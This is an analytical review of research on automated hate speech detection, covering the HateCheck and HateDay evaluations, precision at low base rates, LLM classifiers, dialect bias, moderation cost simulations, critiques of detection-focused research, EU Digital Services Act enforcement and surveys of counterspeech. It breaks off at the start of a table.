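*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests detectors on short English sentences, each written to check one ability, because a drop in F1 does not show which posts a detector gets wrong. The team chose the abilities from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of NGOs that deal with online hate. Of the 29 tests, 18 consist of hateful sentences and 11 of harmless ones that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants", which differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word. Five annotators checked every sentence, and the team dropped the doubtful ones. Of the 3,728 that remained, 69% are hateful.

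The team ran the tests on several systems, including a BERT model fine-tuned on tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues, and Perspective API, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity and for attacks on identity. The table gives each system's accuracy on seven of the tests, with new examples.

| Test | Example | Correct label | BERT | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
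| Direct threat | "I'll beat up the first immigrant who moves in here." | Hateful | 87% | 100% |
| Spaces added between letters | "I d e s p i s e immigrants." | Hateful | 44% | 74% |
| Positive statement about a group | "Immigrants make this town better." | Harmless | 22% | 54% |
| Negated hate | "Nobody should ever hurt an immigrant." | Harmless | 13% | 4% |
| Reclaimed slur | A gay man cheerfully uses an anti-gay slur for himself | Harmless | 40% | 28% |
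| Reply that quotes hate to condemn it | "'Immigrants are thieves' is a horrible thing to post." | Harmless | 27% | 16% |
| Reply that condemns hate without quoting it | "Stop calling immigrants thieves." | Harmless | 29% | 18% |

A platform that deleted everything these systems flagged would have deleted between 71% and 84% of the counterspeech in the last two rows. Several of the NGO employees had complained about counterspeech being deleted. A third system, SiftNinja, classified about 80% of the counterspeech correctly, but mainly because it flagged so little, catching only 9% of the hateful sentences. BERT's accuracy also varied by group. On sentences that differed only in the group they named, it was 35% for women and about 70% for each of the other six groups.

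These results date from the winter of 2020 to 2021, and Jigsaw has updated Perspective API since. HateCheck tests sentences without a surrounding conversation or image, and it leaves out humour because people disagree too much about when a joke is hateful. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only the absence of a particular weakness. The mix of sentences is artificial, so the scores don't measure how often a detector would make each mistake on a live platform. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages, with 25 tests for Mandarin and 27 for each of the others. It drops reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages.

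### Why precision collapses when hate is rare

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 7,000 (0.7%) are hateful. Its detector finds 80% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It therefore flags 5,600 hateful posts and 49,650 others, so its precision is 5,600 out of 55,250, or about 10%.

Now suppose the same detector runs on a research dataset of the same size in which half the posts are hateful. It flags 400,000 hateful posts and 25,000 others, so its precision is about 94%. The detector has not changed. Only the base rate, the share of posts that are hateful, has. In general:

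precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

If recall stayed at 80%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.56% for half of the platform's flags to be correct.

The false-alarm rate also changes on ordinary posts. Research datasets built by keyword search contain many harmless posts that look hateful, while many ordinary posts are about things like lunch or football and are easy to classify. So a detector's benchmark score isn't enough to work out its precision on ordinary posts, and someone has to label a random sample of them.

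### HateDay

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on a large random sample of ordinary tweets. The sample came from all 375 million tweets posted in a 24-hour period beginning on 21 September 2022. It contained 240,000 original tweets, with 20,000 for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and 20,000 for each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided the final label.

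On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by a ratio that ranged from 2.5 to 1 in French to 19 to 1 in Portuguese.

The team then tested publicly available classifiers for each language, Perspective API, and two LLMs, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. They compared the systems by average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks hateful posts above others. The researchers sort the posts from the highest detector score to the lowest, calculate the precision so far at each hateful post, and average these values. If a list contains two hateful posts, in first and fourth place, the precision is 1 out of 1 at the first and 2 out of 4 at the second, so the average precision is 75%. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random ranking scores roughly the base rate.

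Across all systems, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on a pool of existing research datasets, and 9.4% on HateDay.

Some of this fall occurs because hate is much rarer in HateDay than in HateCheck. A random ranking would score about 69% on the English HateCheck and about 0.7% on HateDay, so 87.2% is less impressive than it looks and 9.4% is well above chance. The low score still matters to moderators, who have to work with posts as they come. The table gives results for Perspective API, the best system in most languages, and shows how little the benchmark reveals about performance on ordinary posts.

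| Language | Average precision on HateCheck | Average precision on HateDay |
|---|---|---|
| French | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 96.0% | 34.1% |
| German | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Portuguese | 94.6% | 14.5% |
| Arabic | 89.6% | 10.2% |
| English | 95.1% | 10.1% |

HateCheck results suggest that Perspective API should work about as well in English as in French. On ordinary tweets, however, it did far worse in English than in French, even though English is the most researched language.

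Posts that were offensive but not hateful caused the most false alarms. They made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample, and in English, Arabic and Portuguese they outnumbered hateful posts at the very top of the list. Davidson and colleagues described this problem in 2017, but it is worse on a live platform because offensive language is much more common there than hate. Other false alarms quoted hate speech to report or question it, or were replies that annotators might have judged hateful if they had seen the conversation.

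The detectors also missed hate against targets that researchers have studied less. Political groups, which the HateDay definition includes, accounted for 66% of the German hate speech but appear much less often in research datasets. Detection was better in samples whose targets more closely matched those in existing datasets (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data was not significantly related to performance. This evidence is only suggestive because there are just 12 samples. India had a close match and the best average precision, 42.9%, but it also had the most hate speech, which raises average precision by itself.

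The sample is also limited to text from one platform on one day. Even 20,000 tweets include few hateful ones, 31 in Kenya and 430 in India, so individual scores are uncertain. Tonneau and colleagues could test only public systems, not the platforms' private ones, which can also draw on a user's history and reports from other users.

### Stronger language models

Llama 3.1 and Aya 23 did worse than the best trained classifiers on HateDay, but the team lacked the computing power for bigger models and tested only versions with 8 billion parameters, which were small even for 2024. Its prompt also asked whether a post was "hateful" or "non-hateful" without giving a definition.

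GPT-5-mini, a newer model, did well on a benchmark. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, had it label about 7,800 texts that other LLMs had written about 34 identity groups. People had labelled 46% of the texts as hateful. GPT-5-mini had a recall of 92%, a precision of 82% and an F1 of 0.865. TweetHate, an older classifier trained for the task, had an F1 of 0.864 and higher precision.

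GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 748 of roughly 4,200 harmless texts, or 18%. At that rate, its precision would be below 4% on a platform where 0.7% of posts are hateful. That estimate is surely too pessimistic, since every text in the benchmark came from a prompt about an identity group and few ordinary posts are so hard to judge. The model's F1 was 0.96 on texts about Christians but only 0.75 on texts about Asian people.

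Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on ordinary posts in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. The team, made up of the HateDay researchers and several new colleagues, labelled 540,000 tweets from the same day as HateDay, this time by the wording of Twitter's own policy. They gave GPT-5.1 a definition of hate speech and examples in the prompt. It found most of the hateful tweets, but only at very low precision, much like the older classifiers. All the systems did particularly badly in non-European languages.

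The definition of hate speech affects a detector's precision, whatever the model, because it changes the share of posts that count as hateful. Twitter's policy did not protect political groups, and under it 0.29% of tweets were hateful, less than half the HateDay figure. Most of the difference probably comes from the narrower definition. With 0.29% of posts hateful, a model that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest would have a precision of 21%.

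Stronger models released since GPT-5.1 may well do better, but disagreement among the human annotators limits how high any model can score. The annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.50) on whether a tweet was hateful, offensive or neutral. A model that separates hateful from offensive tweets slightly differently from the annotators will produce many false alarms, even where its classifications are defensible.

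Explicitly violent phrases are also unreliable evidence of a call for violence. The researchers searched all 375 million tweets for nine phrases that call for killing a group, six of them aimed at Jews, such as "death to Jews" in English, French and Spanish. They judged five of the 90 matches to be genuine calls for violence, so a filter that flagged every match would have been wrong 85 times. Those 85 tweets presumably quoted the phrases, condemned them or used them in some other sense.

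Platforms that buy a detector also have to choose between products that score the same sentences differently. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Mistral Large, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective API. The test used more than 1.3 million sentences that combined the names of 125 groups with hateful, positive and neutral phrases, so that each group received the same insults and the same praise. On the hateful sentences, the average score ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. On hateful sentences about "woke people", Mistral's service averaged 0.94 and OpenAI's 0.42.

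These scores are on different scales, which makes the gaps between them look wider than they are. OpenAI's service seemed to flag anything above about 0.40 and Mistral's anything above about 0.63, so a score of 0.5 led to opposite verdicts. The general-purpose LLMs had no fixed threshold. Claude and GPT-4o labeled almost any hateful sentence containing certain slurs as hate speech, whatever score they gave it, but for other groups they applied the label only at higher scores.

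The systems differed most over praise that contained a slur, as in "All [slur] are great people". Claude scored such sentences about Black people at 0.86 or higher, while OpenAI's service scored them at 0.14 or lower. When the slur was antisemitic, the average score across all seven systems was 0.53.

Fasching and Lelkes gave the LLMs no definition of hate speech, to see what each system classifies as hate speech by default. A platform that put its policy in the prompt might therefore get more consistent results. Sentences like the ones with slurs have no agreed right answer, so the experiment cannot show which system is correct. It does show that two platforms with identical rules could treat the same sentence differently because they were using different software.

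### Dialect

Detectors can also treat people differently depending on how they write. Yin and Zubiaga cite tests in which detectors labelled tweets in African American English as offensive or hateful more often than tweets in "white" English, and other work in which detectors missed more abuse in "white" English. The first kind of test, unlike the second, relies on the assumption that hateful posts are equally common in both groups, because its tweets were labelled for dialect but not for hate.

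Some of the bias comes from the labels. In one experiment, researchers told a mostly white group of annotators which dialect each tweet was probably in and asked them to use it as a clue to the author's ethnic identity. The annotators became significantly less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. A detector trained on labels collected without this instruction would learn the harsher judgements as if they were correct.

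Developers have tried to correct this bias, for example by adding harmless posts that mention minority groups to the training data or by penalising the model for relying on words such as "gay". Yin and Zubiaga find that measures of bias and ordinary scores such as F1 seldom improve together. If the test labels are biased, a fairer detector can lose points for disagreeing with them without being less accurate.

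Differences in how people use English can affect detection across whole countries. On the Nigerian tweets in HateDay, a classifier built from Nigerian data had an average precision of 30.9%, against 8.6% for Perspective API. Nigerians often mix English with other languages, which software built mainly on American English handles badly. The comparison somewhat favors the local classifier, because the HateDay guidelines drew on the definition its developers had used. Perspective API does not support Urdu at all, so *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), which tests LLMs on Urdu posts, leaves Perspective API out.

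Fasching and Lelkes varied the group under attack but not the writer's dialect, so they did not test whether dialect affects what detectors flag. A system could protect every group equally from hate speech and still flag more posts by Black users.

### Ranking posts for human review

A precision of 10% is too low for deleting every flagged post automatically. It may be acceptable if flagged posts only go to a moderator, who can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds. The moderator would leave up a reply that quotes hate to condemn it.

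For this purpose a detector only has to put most of the hate near the top of the list. The nearer the top it is, the fewer posts people have to read. In HateDay, people using the best public systems would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones, or 19,300 tweets a day for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. Reading 1% of tweets caught between 20% and 40% of the hate in most samples. The team doubted whether review on the larger scale was feasible or desirable, partly because constant exposure to such material can harm reviewers.

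Tonneau and colleagues were much more optimistic in their 2026 study. Their best classifiers placed half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of the list, and they changed the goal from finding every hateful tweet to reducing how many people see them. They simulated a system that ranks tweets by hate score and early engagement (likes, replies, retweets and quotes), so that moderators first read the posts most likely to spread. In the simulation, three moderators check each tweet, and each moderator checks 100 tweets an hour.

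With the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023, this system would have prevented about 25% of engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. In German it would have cost about $21 million a year, less than half the maximum fine under the German law then in force. The cost for all eight languages together would have been 7.9% of revenue. About 1,000 moderators achieved a large reduction in German, while a comparable reduction in Arabic required at least ten times as many.

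The team concludes from this that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money rather than because of technical limits. Twitter's record gives this some support. Five months after the sample day, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and they had disappeared only slightly more often than harmless ones. Scams had disappeared far more often, so the company was evidently able to act on some kinds of content.

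The simulation probably makes review look somewhat easier than it would be. It uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to rank the tweets and to measure the exposure that moderators prevent. A real platform would know that figure only after the ten minutes had passed, and would have to guess which posts would spread later. The simulation also assumes that three moderators reach the right verdict, on a question where trained annotators agreed only moderately. On the other hand, the team priced a slower, more careful process than platforms probably use, and it had no access to the platforms' private detectors, which may rank posts better.

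## The case for looking beyond detection

Since 2019 several computer scientists have argued that their field concentrates on finding hateful posts and neglects the question of what to do with them. Parker and Ruths (2023), in *Is hate speech detection the solution the world wants?*, searched two large databases of computing research for work on hate speech or offensive language and found that almost 90% of the papers dealt only with detection. The share was 89% at the leading conferences. Ruths had earlier worked on the counterspeech guide by Benesch and colleagues, but he and Parker admit that they had been part of the trend.

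### Three changes to the agenda

In *A Just and Comprehensive Strategy for Using NLP to Address Online Abuse*, Jurgens, Chandrasekharan and Hemphill (2019) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, to study a wider range of abuse. They also called for preventing abuse as well as reacting to it, and for working towards justice instead of only removing hateful posts.

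Jurgens and colleagues argue that classifiers cover only part of the spectrum of abuse. Some rare abuse puts people in physical danger without any hateful wording. For example, a post with a phone number is harmless if it urges readers to call their political representative but dangerous if it is part of a harassment campaign. Other abuse is common and subtle, such as condescension or telling someone that their situation isn't that bad, and some people find it as hurtful as open insults. The right label also depends on where a post appears. "Keep up the weight loss!" is encouraging in a dieting group and dangerous in one that promotes anorexia. Jurgens and colleagues therefore want detectors that respect each community's norms, though they recognise that some communities, such as Reddit's r/fatpeoplehate, celebrate abuse.

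Jurgens and colleagues want to prevent abuse because existing software acts only after somebody has posted it. Once two people have insulted each other, both have to lose face to make peace, so it is better to step in earlier. Researchers had already shown that software can predict whether a Wikipedia discussion will turn toxic. Jurgens and colleagues also propose software that shows an author which part of a message may offend and suggests another wording. A third proposal is to automate what helpful bystanders do, as in one experiment where a bot replied to people who used a racist slur.

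Their idea of justice draws on three theories. The capabilities approach to social justice starts from what people are able to do, so a community would state what its members can expect, such as being able to express emotion, as well as what it forbids. Restorative justice lets victims and offenders decide together what should follow an offence, such as a ban or an apology. Procedural justice holds that people are more likely to follow rules if they accept the authority behind them as legitimate, so software that flags a post should be able to show why the post broke a rule. By these standards, a platform could delete every hateful post and still fail, because the people under attack might not feel able to take part.

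Much of this agenda is still detection, but of a harder kind. Recognising condescension, predicting a quarrel and finding the offensive part of a draft are all classification tasks, and detectors already did badly on implicit hate. The paper contains no experiment, so it can't show that anyone would be better off. Its most practical proposal is that researchers state who will use a detector's labels and measure how much work it saves moderators, how quickly it lets them respond and how much of the most severe abuse it finds. The 2026 moderation simulation by Tonneau and colleagues comes close to this kind of evaluation.

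### What governments, nonprofits and platforms write

Parker and Ruths wanted to know whether anyone outside computing shared the field's interest in detection. They collected English-language laws, party programmes and government reports; nonprofits' statements and proposals; and large platforms' policies and blog posts. Many described hate speech as a problem, but only 35 discussed how to respond to it. Parker and Ruths read each of these 35 as a story in which four kinds of character (individuals, nonprofits, platforms and governments) could fill five roles. The table shows their reading of two of the texts.

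| Role | Liberal Party of Canada, on protecting Canadians from online harm | Tumblr's community guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Villain, who does the harm | Platforms, because they host hateful content | Individuals who create hateful content |
| Victim | Individuals who encounter hate speech | Nobody |
| Detector, who finds the hate speech | Nobody | Individuals who report it |
| Responder, who acts on it | Nobody | The platform |
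| Governor, who makes the rules | The government | The platform |

Governments mostly cast platforms as responders and want to keep control of the rules. They don't assume that a response means deletion, and half simply ask platforms to start by monitoring their content. Nonprofits concentrate on the harm to individuals, but in most of their texts the villain is a government or platform that violates people's freedoms through surveillance or censorship. Platforms explain how users can report a post and what happens next. They sometimes mention automated detection but rarely describe how it works. All three groups agree that platforms should respond, but governments and platforms each want to decide alone what the response should be.

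Parker and Ruths conclude from this that almost nobody outside computer science discusses automated detection. They ask their colleagues to find out what tools other groups need, and to evaluate a detector's effects on people as seriously as its accuracy. Computer scientists might, for example, help a nonprofit study the hate speech in one community so that the nonprofit can write effective counterspeech, or help a platform design moderation by its own users, which would need no automated detector. Parker and Ruths expect such research to produce fewer papers, and they want journals and conferences to accept that.

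The evidence doesn't quite answer the question in their title. Their framework records who fills each role, but they dropped a plan to record what each text wanted done because the texts had so little to do with automated detection. An organisation that doesn't mention a tool may take it for granted. A government that tells platforms to monitor billions of posts is asking for automated detection, even if it doesn't use the term. Platforms also have a good reason not to discuss their detectors, since users could exploit the details. And public statements show what organisations want people to read, which may differ from what they do and from what reduces hate. The evidence better supports the finding that there is a dispute over who decides, because the texts address it directly.

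### A detector in a Finnish election

*The Datafication of Hate* (Laaksonen, Haapoja and colleagues, 2020) describes a project with the kind of collaboration that Parker and Ruths would later recommend. An NGO started the project before the Finnish municipal elections of April 2017, working with a second NGO, a software company, researchers from two universities and the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, a government office. They told all the political parties that they would monitor candidates' public posts on Facebook and Twitter, then checked them every day for the month before the vote.

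The researchers trained an SVM on word counts from ordinary Finns' messages in political Facebook groups and on a discussion board. Four people needed almost six hours of practice before they agreed well enough on the labels (a kappa above 0.7). One of them didn't know a Finnish nickname for people of colour and took it for a man's name. In testing, 79% of the messages that the detector flagged were hateful, and it found 31% of the hateful messages. About 28% of the test messages were hateful, a far higher share than would be expected in messages from election candidates.

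The candidates published 26,618 posts during the month, and the detector classified 205 of them as hate speech. Lawyers at the ombudsman's office checked the results by hand and decided that five posts contained hate speech that required further measures and that another 43 came close. A person, not the detector, had found the one post that the office reported to the police. Parties received two letters about their candidates' posts.

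The partners were disappointed. One NGO representative had imagined a dashboard that would show the level of anger online, but the system produced spreadsheets. The interviewee from the ombudsman's office complained about having to read far more messages than expected because the system "couldn't be trusted in any way".

The public reaction was worse. Critics called the project the "thought police" and compared it to the Stasi. The newspaper of the nationalist Finns Party attacked it, and one of the party's politicians put an official question to the Minister of Justice. Participants received death threats. Laaksonen and colleagues acknowledge that the most visible result of their hate speech monitor was more hate speech, much of it against the ombudsman's office.

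The project only partly supports Parker and Ruths's account. An NGO and a government office did want automated detection, at least until they had tried it, and close collaboration didn't make the detector useful. But it does support their demand that researchers evaluate consequences, since measuring accuracy would not have predicted the threats. The project was a small pilot without its own funding. A modern language model would probably have ranked the posts better, but that would have done little to placate people who objected to a government office monitoring candidates at all.

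The project also aimed to encourage respectful language, and the warning to the parties may have made some candidates more careful. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell whether it did.

### Who has benefited from detection research

In *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?*, Wong (2024) looked for signs of benefit across the field. The paper introducing Davidson and colleagues' dataset had 2,861 citations on Google Scholar but only two in Overton, a database of policy documents. Wong also rated 48 detection systems published between 2016 and 2020, taken from Jahan and Oussalah's survey, against eight principles of responsible NLP.

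The systems did well on the principles that matter most to other researchers. Wong found good evidence of reliability, such as published data and proper evaluation, for 81% of them, and 52% were open to challenge by outsiders, for example through public competitions. But Wong found no evidence of accountability, such as ethical approval or a role for affected people in the design, for 46 of the 48. Only one team had worked with the groups under attack, the same team that developed its data with NGOs in 2019 and added counter-questions to the list of counterspeech strategies. Wong gives several of the other principles different names in different parts of the paper, so their scores are hard to interpret.

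These figures show how little researchers did to involve the people they hoped to protect, but they are weaker evidence about whether the research helped those people. Wong rated only the training data and what researchers had published about them, and a badly documented dataset could still have improved a platform's moderation. The citation counts also lack a baseline, and policy documents may rarely cite computing papers on any subject.

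Wong's later paper, *Stronger Together* (2025), describes a detector that scored well but was useless in practice. Wong fine-tuned a multilingual transformer on the data from Davidson and colleagues, reached an accuracy of 89%, and ran it on 10,000 tweets a month from New Zealand between June 2018 and May 2023. The detector found no hate speech, even though the period included the Christchurch mosque attacks.

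A second version of the detector, with extra training on New Zealand tweets, did find some hateful tweets in a larger sample, but the number stayed between 486 and 588 a year. A research group that relied largely on qualitative evidence had reported a rise in hate against LGBTQ+ people. Both results may be correct, since the group looked at several platforms and the detector covered only tweets. Wong concludes that researchers should turn to social methods and work with communities, advocates and policymakers.

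Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022), in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, share much of this criticism but want to rebuild detection. They argue that current detectors cannot avoid harming minorities, who suffer both when a detector misses an attack on them and when it flags their own posts. They recommend narrower definitions that state which groups and places a detector is for, and labels that record annotators' disagreements. They favour "design justice", under which affected communities share ownership of the technology and researchers give more weight to those communities' experience than to their own expertise. They also ask who should answer for a detector's mistakes and how to compensate the victims, questions that a platform would also face if it replied to posts instead of deleting them.

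### Deleting, answering and the options in between

Most detection studies don't cover what should happen to a post afterwards or how to deal with mistakes, as Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser found in *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), their survey of the field's ethics. Many studies report accuracies of around 80%, which means about one decision in five is wrong.

Deleting hateful posts restricts freedom of expression, and critics of moderation often treat that as a reason to leave them up. Kiritchenko and colleagues reply that threats and abuse silence people too, so protecting the dignity of minorities also protects their freedom to speak. This is a good argument for acting against hate speech, but it doesn't settle which posts to delete. Kiritchenko and colleagues would remove content that is explicit and severely offensive, may lead to violence, or is illegal. They want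 other responses to implicit abuse, much of which breaks neither the law nor a platform's rules.

A platform can quarantine a post that its detector flags as abusive. It holds the post back and warns the sender and the recipient, and the recipient decides whether to see it. If the post is public, each user decides. A platform can also ask users to confirm that they want to send a message it has flagged as offensive, or it can change a default. The online game League of Legends, for example, made players opt in to chat with the opposing team. Abusive conversations fell significantly and positive ones increased.

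These responses differ in how much they depend on a detector and in how much harm a mistake does.

| Response | How the platform or user finds the post | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Detector or user report | A harmless post disappears |
| Quarantine | Detector | Readers see a warning and have to click to read a harmless post |
| Prompt before posting | Detector that checks the draft | The author has to confirm a harmless message |
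| Reply | Detector, user report or a passing reader | Somebody rebukes an author who did nothing wrong |
| Changed default, such as opt-in chat | No search necessary | None, though some friendly conversations may never start |

A detector that is too inaccurate for deletion may therefore be good enough for quarantine, but it may not be good enough for automatic replies. At a precision of 10%, which is realistic when hate is rare, nine out of ten replies would go to people who had posted nothing hateful, some of them counterspeakers. People can answer hateful posts without a detector, but only the posts they happen to see. Parker and Ruths accept this reliance on detection. They call finding hate speech an important first step, and their example of a useful collaboration on counterspeech starts with detection.

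Kiritchenko and colleagues make two further claims for counterspeech. The first is that it can be more effective than deletion against online extremism, for which they cite a single paper from 2014. That is thin support for preferring counterspeech in general, since extremist propaganda is only part of online hate. The second is that users can repost deleted content on another platform. That is true, but deletion may still help, because the new audience may be smaller and may not include the people under attack, whereas a reply leaves the hateful post where it was. To show that deletion only moves hate, researchers would have to follow the same users across platforms and compare how much hate they post and how many people read it.

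Deleting hateful posts and replying to them can also conflict. When a platform deletes a post, bystanders usually lose the chance to read the replies, but leaving it up for the sake of the replies exposes more people to the hate. The law limits this choice for illegal posts.

### Platform rules and EU law in late 2026

In January 2025, Meta shifted from automatically detecting hateful content to acting mainly on user reports, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Users now do much of the detecting, as in the Tumblr guidelines that Parker and Ruths read.

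The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, believes that Meta's looser moderation has had bad results. Hutchinson's *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (2026) reports that the group found hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026), which appeared a day later and probably describes the same research, reports a steep rise in violent threats against members of Congress. Meta denies that the changes led to more antisemitic content. Comparing comments before and after January 2025 can't show whether the changes increased hate, because US politics also changed that month, when a new president took office. The drop in the number of posts that Meta acts on can't show this either, because less hate and less enforcement would both reduce that number.

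A system that depends on reports also needs reporting to be easy. In *Your report is important to us*, EU DisinfoLab accuses platforms of designing long and burdensome procedures that discourage users from reporting illegal content, although EU law requires user-friendly ones. Hutchinson (2026) reported on 30 November that Meta had made it easier for people in the EU to flag illegal content.

Platforms still make many moderation mistakes, both by deleting too much and by deleting too little. The German article *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, which hears users' complaints about both kinds of mistake, had disagreed with platforms' decisions in more than 1,700 cases. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, overruled the company for leaving up a deepfake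 video that contained hate speech against refugees.

The EU law in question is the Digital Services Act (DSA). Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, a legal summary updated in October 2026, explains that the law's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that about 10% of the EU's population use every month. In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list. These companies must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, and independent auditors check their work. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to human rights, so a company that deletes too much lawful speech may also have a problem under the DSA. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can seek a ban only in extreme cases, essentially if a platform refuses to remove illegal content, and a court has to be involved.

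The EU also has a code of conduct on hate speech, which the European Commission brought into the DSA framework on 20 January 2025, the same month as Meta's changes. *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +* (European Commission, 2025) lists 12 signatories, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. For the largest platforms, following the code may count as an appropriate way to reduce their risks. According to the Belgian regulator BIPT, the authorities can encourage a signatory to take further measures if regular assessments show that it doesn't systematically respect the code. The Commission has also recommended that signatories publish the outcomes of their measures and how many people illegal posts reached before removal, both of which would be more informative than a count of deleted posts.

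The code covers only illegal hate speech, meaning whatever national law defines as hate speech, including where that law goes further than the EU's 2008 Framework Decision (Lacourt, 2025, *Revised code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*). The same post can therefore be illegal in one member state and legal in another. If neither the law nor the platform's rules forbid a post, as may be the case with "Immigrants are thieves who live off the rest of us", it may well get no response unless other users answer it.

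*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes enforcement of the DSA as "in full swing". It appeared on 1 December, as companies were publishing their annual risk assessments and audits, which cover both illegal content and freedom of expression. Hate speech doesn't seem to have been the main concern of enforcement so far. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's review, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), concentrated on children's safety and addictive design.

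## What the surveys of counterspeech cover

About a tenth of computing papers on hate speech go beyond detection, and these include the research on counterspeech. Computer scientists began to survey that research around 2021, some in a few pages of a broader survey and others in surveys devoted to it.

### Replies in general surveys

*Mining the online infosphere* (Adak, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) covers topics from Wikipedia to scientific citations and biased news, and discusses counterspeech only in a short passage after one on detection. Adak and colleagues present counterspeech as the next step, since a platform that has found hateful posts has to keep them from spreading. They consider replies more promising than deletions and suspensions, which may violate free speech. A program could write and post the replies by itself, or moderators could edit its drafts. Adak and colleagues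 think the second option is more practical because a good reply depends on social and political circumstances that software handles badly. In one early study, only about 10% of the generated replies were proper answers to the hate speech.

The surveys do not settle whether counterspeech works. One study found less hate on German Twitter after an organised group began replying to it, but Adak and colleagues point out that something else may have caused the drop. They nonetheless conclude that counterspeech is faster and more flexible than other responses and can deal with extremism in any language. They offer no evidence for this, and they note in the same survey that most hate speech models were developed for English. They also propose a single system that would detect hate speech and then counter it.

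Three years later, *Recent Advances in Online Hate Speech Moderation* treats counterspeech as a main task alongside detection, but only four of the 27 public datasets it lists contain material for countering hate. All four consist of text, so the list includes no example replies to hateful memes or videos. One of the four pairs hateful posts with toned-down versions of the same posts instead of replies.

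Kapil and Ekbal's *A Survey on Combating Hate Speech through Detection and Prevention in English* also groups replying with rewriting, since its "prevention" covers both generating counter-narratives and style transfer, which here means rephrasing an offensive text as an inoffensive one.

### Counterspeech and neighbouring tasks

Bonaldi and colleagues distinguish rewriting a post from answering it. Several other tasks also produce text that resembles counterspeech. The table gives new examples of what four of them might produce for the post "Immigrants are thieves who live off the rest of us".

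| Task | Result | Example | Difference from counterspeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxification | A politer version of the post | "Immigrants take more than their share from the rest of us." | The prejudice is still there |
| Hope speech | A comment that is optimistic or seeks peace | "This town has come through worse." | It need not answer hate speech or disagree with anyone |
| Counter-argument | A reply that disputes the claim or the reasoning | "They can't be living off us. Most are too lazy to fill in the forms." | It can be a rebuttal and still be hateful |
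| Fact-checking | A verdict on a factual claim, with reasons | "The police here don't record where thieves were born, so nobody can know this." | A false claim need not be hateful, and counterspeech need not contain evidence |

Detoxification is the furthest from counterspeech, because it rewrites a post instead of answering it. A platform that detoxified posts automatically might even make hate harder to find, because detectors do much worse on implicit hate than on slurs and threats. Fact-checking is the closest, since a polite reply that corrects a false claim about immigrants is both a fact-check and counterspeech that uses the strategy of presenting facts.

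Sound reasoning isn't enough to make a good counter-argument. Bonaldi and colleagues give the example of answering a call to kill all Jews by saying there are alternatives, such as converting them to Buddhism. This reply opposes the killing, but no NGO would want to post it.

Two other tasks involve responding to different kinds of text. Counter-trolling is responding to people who provoke others for amusement. One of its recognised strategies is to insult the troll back, which guides to counterspeech discourage. Prosocial dialogue involves responding to statements that are unsafe but not hateful, such as a confession that the writer saw someone overdose and told nobody.

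Other surveys define counterspeech differently. Chung and colleagues treat hope speech as a type of counterspeech and include research on it. *Counter Hate Speech in Social Media* (Alsagheer, Mansourifar and Shi, 2022) applies the term "counter hate speech" to deletion and legal bans, which it calls "hard", as well as to replies, which it calls "soft". These choices affect which papers a survey includes, and therefore how large the field appears to be.

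### Four reviews and their counts

*Countering Online Hate Speech* (2021), by Chaudhary, Saxena and Meng, was one of the first surveys devoted to counterspeech. Later reviewers disagree about what it covers. Chung and colleagues cite it as a review of ways to generate replies, while Bonaldi and colleagues list it with surveys mainly about how well counterspeech works in the real world.

The reviews that followed had four different aims. Alsagheer and colleagues studied the effect of counterspeech on social media, and Chung and colleagues studied what makes it effective. Bonaldi and colleagues wrote a step-by-step guide for researchers. In *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined how much the people the research is meant to help take part in it.

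| Review | Search | Papers | Chief finding |
|---|---|---|---|
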